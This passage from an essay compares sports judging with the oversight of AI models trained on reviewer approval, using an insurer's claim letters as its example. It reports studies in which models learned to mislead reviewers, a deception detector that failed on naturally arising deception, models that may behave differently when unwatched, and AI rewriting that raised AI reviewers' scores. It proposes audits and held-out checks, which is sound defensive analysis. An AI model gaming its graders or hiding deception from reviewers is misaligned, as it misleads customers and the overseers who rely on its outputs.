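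Rotating judges prevents a competitor from getting to know one of them well. But if an insurer trains its AI on every reviewer's decisions, rotation only gives the AI a broader sample of what reviewers like. Changing how reviewers check claims would help more than rotating them. For example, a well-written letter can't influence a reviewer who decides the claim without reading it.

Gymnastics officials review the judges' work on video after a competition, with more time than the judges had. This can work even if the competitor knows every judge, as long as the review uses evidence that the competitor's presentation can't change. Wen and colleagues could tell that their models had become more misleading only because they had such evidence. For the reading questions, they had correct answers established by people without a time limit, and for the programming problems, they had an average of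 34 tests per problem.

The later check loses value if its results become a target for training. A model rewarded for passing certain tests can learn to pass those particular tests, and adding another may only teach it to pass that one too. The insurer should keep some audit cases, and the methods used to check them, away from whoever trains the AI. It should also audit drafts that went out without review, since a reward-seeking model may behave differently when it predicts that its output won't be graded.

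**Revising the scoring rules.** Skating's change to its bonus worked because the trick was visible and skaters needed time to redesign their programmes. An AI can adapt much faster, because a developer may retrain a model within weeks and a reward-seeking model might change its behaviour as soon as it reads the new rubric. The insurer should therefore revise the rubric when audits find a problem, rather than wait for a four-year cycle. Audits might find, for example, that a feature reviewers like, such as a confident tone, no longer goes with correct decisions, but a revision can't fix a weakness that nobody has noticed.

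**Penalising deception.** In 2017, English football introduced a two-match ban for players who deceived a referee into awarding a penalty or sending off an opponent. The Football Association could bring a charge only if all three members of a panel agreed after studying the video separately. Oumar Niasse of Everton was the first Premier League player banned under the rule, for exaggerating the effect of normal contact, but his team kept the goal it scored from the penalty.

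A penalty deters people only if they expect it to cost more than deception gains them. If d is the chance of detection, P the penalty and G the gain from succeeding, that requires:

d × P > (1 − d) × G

With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter deception. With a 5% chance, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. However, training an AI with penalties only makes detected deception less common, and leaves undetected deception as rewarding as before. After many rounds of training, the deception that remains may be the kind reviewers can't detect.

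Automatic detectors may not solve this. Wen and colleagues tested one that looks for deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on misleading outputs that arose from ordinary training. Seeded items could fail in the same way, because reviewers who still catch earlier models' errors may miss the new model's. The insurer should therefore add the new model's own mistakes to the seeded items after each training run.

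Penalties make more sense for people and companies. If a supplier trains the insurer's AI, the contract can reduce the supplier's fee for each serious error an independent audit finds in drafts that reviewers approved. The supplier then loses money when its AI's drafts are persuasive but wrong.

### Scattered and shared weaknesses

Baumann and colleagues argue that these problems aren't a reason to prefer AI graders in scientific peer review, even though AI graders don't get tired and can apply the same rubric to every case. Human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel when an editor combines several reviews, while AI models trained on similar data share more of their mistakes. A trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, whereas one that works on an AI grader may work everywhere that people use that grader or a similar model.

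In one test, an AI rewrote 60 conference papers to get better reviews, without any new experiments. The test had 24 versions, one for each combination of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. On average, scores rose by 0.45 on a ten-point scale, and each reviewing model raised more scores than it lowered. The rewriting cost about 25 cents a paper and needed no hidden messages to the reviewer. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support.

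An increase of 0.45 is modest, and clearer writing might deserve part of it. The experiment measured only AI reviewers' scores, so we don't know whether the same rewriting would have impressed people. It still supports the argument, because it shows that one easy method can influence several graders at once.

The best reply is that people share weaknesses too. Bailey led baseball in extra strikes two years running, in front of many different umpires. Wen and colleagues' reading model learned from one set of people and misled another. Averaging reviewers' judgments doesn't remove the errors they share, and training a model to win approval favors outputs that exploit those errors. Human review is also very noisy. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, which found that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different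 decision from other reviewers.

A shared grader can also be easier to repair. An organisation can test an AI grader against thousands of misleading drafts before using it, and a correction then reaches every copy. Retraining 30 people takes longer, and the results vary more from person to person. But anyone who can get the same grader, or a similar one, can practise against it thousands of times in private. Someone practising on the insurer's human reviewers would have to send them bad drafts, which the reviewers might notice.

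In Korean baseball, one system calls every pitch in the league, so any error in it affects everyone. Yet catchers have almost no way to exploit it because it measures the ball directly, which suggests that sharing a grader is not the main danger. An AI that grades another AI's letter is much easier to game because it reads words the other system chose. The insurer can reduce this weakness by having its grader decide the claim from the policy and the claim file, and only then comparing that decision with the draft letter.

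The argument for human reviewers is therefore strongest when they fail on different cases from the AI graders. To test this, the insurer could collect drafts that misled one group and, after correcting the customers' decisions, show copies to the other group among its seeded items. If people catch most of the drafts that fooled the AI graders, adding a human reviewer is worth the cost. If both groups approve the same wrong drafts, the insurer needs a check that doesn't depend on how the draft reads, such as a plumber's inspection of the pipe.
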